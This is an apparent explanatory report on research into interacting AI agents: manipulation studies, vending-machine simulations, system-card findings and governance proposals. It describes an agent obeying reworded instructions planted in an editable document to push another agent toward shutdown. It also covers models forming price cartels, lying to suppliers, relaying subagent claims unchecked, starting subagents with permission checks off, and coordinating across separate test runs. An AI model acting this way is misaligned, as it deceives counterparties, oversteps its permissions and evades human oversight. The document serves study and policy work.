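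The worst case of harm passing between agents began with a shared document. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half of them at first, but eventually followed all of them after the researcher reworded them. It sent another agent manipulative emails intended to make that agent shut down. Ash also gave the link, without being asked, to an agent the researcher hadn't approached, which extended his influence to that agent.

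The team also tried to create loops. When a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages, the two agents designed a protocol to coordinate their work, and Flux started a background program to check for new messages indefinitely. One version of the paper reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days, but the project's website now gives about one hour, after which the agents stopped on their own. The shorter figure is probably right, because Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions* collects corrections proposed after checking the paper against its logs. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. Ash correctly explained the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux recovered after about six minutes.

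Some of the exchanges were helpful. Doug, one of the Claude agents, taught the other, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. Without being told to, Doug also warned Mira that a researcher's requests to both of them for file access looked manipulative. Mira had already complied, but said it would refuse such requests in future. The team found no record of this new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation. In a separate test, an agent refused to post a message designed to make other agents leak data and spread false information.

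Another apparent success was less solid. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents refused to believe it, and each treated the other's agreement as support. But their agreement added little, because both had checked the claim by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled. Doug's reply also raised the possibility that the email was a test, so models can suspect an experiment even when it runs in a live setting.

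Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate their rates. The paper presents 16 cases and counts ten substantial vulnerabilities, but these numbers don't give a failure rate because the team didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions. The software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed doing, but the agents rarely acted on their own in response. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how agents respond to manipulative people than about what they do when they interact only with each other.

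### Open platforms and real incidents

Moltbook offers a much larger group of agents to observe, with 2.6 million registered in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. But observers can't tell from registrations how many agents are active, or from a post on an agent's account whose idea it was. For instance, Ash's first-person account of deleting its own email set-up appeared on Moltbook after its owner asked it to write about the previous day. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash to get other agents to post an accusation against a fictitious person. If this had succeeded, an observer reading only the posts might have concluded that the agents had spread the rumour without being told to.

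The same confusion can arise in a small group. The loop experiments followed an incident in which one owner saw two agents replying to each other endlessly and shut one of them down. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages. To measure how agents influence one another, researchers need the human prompts as well as the agents' posts.

Agents on Moltbook do react to one another's posts. After Ash's post, another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password, though a researcher had given Ash the password as part of a test. A false accusation like this could do damage if agents used such lists to decide whom to trade with. But the case is a single anecdote, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no widely successful self-spreading idea on the site, which is a reason not to assume that agents there are easily swayed.

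In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that were meant to work separately coordinated with one another, in OpenAI's case as a large group. These incidents are the strongest evidence that unwanted coordination can happen outside a simulation built to produce it. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluations concerned and used models that refused less often, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. The incidents also came to light because something went wrong. A handful of them would be alarming among 1,000 comparable runs but much less so among 10 million, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs had no such coordination.

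## How the findings are used in testing, training and policy

Developers have to train and release models without knowing how often their agents will collude or fight in real use. In 2026, for example, Anthropic left some training out of Claude Opus 4.8 because it had found that this training contributed to dishonesty in the previous model, Opus 4.7. Such dishonesty had already appeared in a simulated market.

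### Competing vending machines

The simulated market grew out of a test of a single agent. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and every model failed in some runs. Some models misread delivery schedules, and others got stuck in loops. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain them. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year.

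Vending-Bench Arena places several of these agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can message each other, trade and undercut each other's prices. Andon Labs ranks them by money and describes their misconduct separately, so a model can win by cheating. The instructions can also add pressure; according to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests of Claude, the prompt for Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

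Inc. Russia describes a round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew that they were dealing with other AI systems but not which ones. Each bottled drink cost them $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. This cut its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, but its sales would have tripled if every customer had switched to the cheapest machine. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the lower price the next day. Sol then asked the simulation's management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

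Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs. It offered competitors wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also invented cheaper offers when bargaining with suppliers. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, but those counts are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each model made.

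The messages are clear evidence of explicit collusion, but the cartels seem to have been weak. Opus's matching price cut doesn't show the kind of enforcement that Tran and Yu look for, because any seller that had lost its customers might do the same. Customers may have paid little extra. The models also knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers regarded the results as individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models.

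### The training that Anthropic removed

In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. This training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so Anthropic removed it. Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 and found no clear instances of the concerning conduct seen in earlier models. But the new model made less money because it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals.

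Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs could no longer find deception or attempts to gain power over others. Anderson overstates the change by writing that the bad behaviour, which had included lying, illegal cartels, threats and refused refunds, disappeared when Anthropic removed the training.

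Some of this conduct reappeared in later models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. It was the only model in its Arena round to initiate price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four Arena games, but all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments.

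| Claude model | Collusion | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Yes, in all six runs | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | None found | Yes |

The table makes it harder to be sure what the removed training did. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one part of their training. Anthropic could investigate its training data directly, so its explanation carries more weight than an outsider's guess, but it claims only that the training contributed. Deception later returned, which could mean that similar training came back in another form or that models can learn to deceive suppliers without it. Each model also faced different opponents, and a model cannot form a cartel if its opponents refuse to collude.

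Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to planted instructions. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, considers the removal of the training a likely cause. This is plausible, because scams and planted instructions both exploit an agent's willingness to believe what it reads, but Anthropic links the removal only to scams and poor bargaining.

### What developers and public institutes test

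Most multi-agent tests in system cards measure how much a team of agents can do. For Opus 5, Anthropic used BrowseComp, in which agents search for facts that are hard to find online, and ProgramBench, in which they rebuild a program without seeing its code. Anthropic tried two arrangements. In one, five or ten equal agents, one of them acting as coordinator, saw the whole task and could message each other. In the other, a lead agent could create any number of subagents, which saw only the instructions it gave them.

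The ten-agent team answered 93.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Five agents worked 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a large budget, and ten worked 5.9 times as fast, so the second five added considerable cost but little speed. On ProgramBench, five agents passed 60% of the hidden tests in less than half the time the single agent took.

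A company choosing between one agent and a team needs these numbers, but they don't measure whether the team behaves safely. Rules can also get lost when an agent delegates to subagents, as the opt-out policy did in the marketing email example. Anthropic could test for this by including a rule in the original task and checking whether the subagents' work complies with it.

Anthropic acknowledges that its testing of multi-agent settings has gaps. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, it used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The comparison showed that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Early internal measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without checking them, which resembles the failure in Ma and colleagues' sales workflow. Anthropic promised to include such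 settings in future. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it still described its main automated audit as having "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios".

Monitoring real use partly makes up for this. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with their permission checks turned off. These cases and other ways of getting around safeguards together made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This rate covers only internal use and only what the monitoring detected.

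In August 2026 Anderson wrote that Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from the tests of Opus 5. He overlooked the Opus 4.8 card, which also compares teams with single agents, but his statement suggests that other developers publish few multi-agent evaluations. Anthropic's cards no longer cover Arena. The Opus 4.8 card has sections on Vending-Bench and on Andon Labs' findings, but the Opus 5 card has neither, so information about that model's cartels has to come from other sources.

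Public institutes have observed interaction among AI agents mostly while testing for something else. The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs put Opus 4.8 through 346 simulated situations, looking mainly for attempts to undermine AI safety measures. They found one clear case of serious concern, in which the model went along with bad behaviour started by another AI system. In August the institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs of a cybersecurity test. Some also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this behaviour.

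Andon Labs is also moving from simulated money to real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Having real customers makes the test more realistic than Arena in one respect, but an agent's lies could now harm someone.

### What each kind of reward encourages

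Anderson compares three ways of training agents to work with others. Developers can have agents share the reward for a joint result, as when agents learn to work under an orchestrator agent that hands out tasks. They can instead reward each agent for its own contribution, or have agents compete.

Suppose two agents work on a project, and one of them has an hour to spend. The table shows how four uses of that hour would change its reward under each system, with invented numbers:

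| Use of the hour | Reward for the joint result | Reward for recorded contribution | Reward for being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the other agent's work by 6 points | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| Improve its own work by 4 points | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Take credit for 5 points of the other's work | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Destroy 12 points of the other's work | −12 | 0 | +12 |

The best strategy for the same agent on the same project depends on how it is rewarded. Helping works best if the agent shares the reward, stealing credit if the reward depends on recorded contributions, and sabotage if it depends on being ahead.

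Sharing the reward looks safest in this example, but if the group can raise its score by cheating, every member gains and the reward gives none of them a reason to object. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers training under an orchestrator an important reason why its agents deferred to one another in the Hugging Face incident. Such training also rewards short messages when agents have limited text, and people may find those messages harder to monitor.

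Rewarding contributions should discourage agents from leaving the work to others, but only if the developer can measure who did what. Otherwise agents may learn to exaggerate their contributions, or to make their work hard to understand so that nobody else can claim it. Anderson offers no experiment to support this prediction.

Competition can produce conflict or collusion, depending on what the agents compete for. A cartel can benefit two agents that care about how much money they make, but not two that care only about finishing ahead of each other. In Arena, agents try both to build up a large balance and to beat their rivals, which may be why they form cartels so readily and then break them.

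Training an agent to resist exploitation could also make it harder to correct. A scammer and a supervisor may both tell the agent to drop its plan. An agent that has learned either to ignore or to obey all such messages will treat the two senders alike, so it needs a reliable way to tell who is writing. The trade-off may not be fixed, since Mythos 5 did well both at discounting a liar and at listening to honest colleagues, but those tests didn't involve a supervisor trying to stop it.

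Developers could also use another model to penalise bad conduct during training. Anderson objects that as long as the conduct still earns a high reward, agents have a reason to hide it from the grader. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.8 by removing the training altogether. Similarly, when some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks turned out to reward guessing passwords and related cheating spread to other tasks, Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training. But agents still need to bargain and recognise scams, so a developer that removes training has to find another way to teach these skills.

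### Proposals for policy

In early 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop in Paris on governing AI agents that interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) summarises the resulting proposals in five areas:

- **Identify:** give agents standard identifiers and keep registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
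- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- **Report:** create ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

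Interaction tests have the best experimental support. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a model's results when tested alone didn't predict how a team of its copies would behave, and Shen and colleagues measured a gap in ethics between teams and single agents. These findings justify testing groups, but they don't establish which tests would predict behaviour in use.

The support for identifiers is less direct. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, cooperation depended on knowing how others had behaved, and an agent that can change its name can escape its record. But a lasting identity may also help sellers recognise a cartel partner or punish one that cuts its prices. Whether every agent or only investigators can see the identifiers therefore matters, and none of these experiments compared the two.

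Automatic containment has a precedent in finance, where exchanges halt trading if prices fall too fast. An exchange can do this because every order passes through it. Agents that belong to different companies may have no central point, so someone would have to build one or give several companies the power to stop one another's agents. The closest experimental evidence comes from governance graphs, which reduced signs of collusion in a simulated market where one monitor could observe everything.

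The case for incident reporting and liability rules for AI agents rests mostly on analogy. Makers of self-driving cars report crashes, and courts hold companies responsible for harm, but no experiment described here tested whether similar rules would make groups of agents safer. Reports would also need to include how much the agents were used, so that regulators could calculate the rate of incidents. Liability will be hard to assign when agents from several companies each contributed a step that looked harmless.

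The memo's proposals are nonbinding recommendations. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act among the rules already in force. Its compliance framework for these rules describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and the company also uses outside evaluators. The foundation believes current governance frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise between different companies' systems. Anthropic's disclosures are consistent with that view, since the company already had its compliance framework when it called its coverage of multi-agent scenarios thin.
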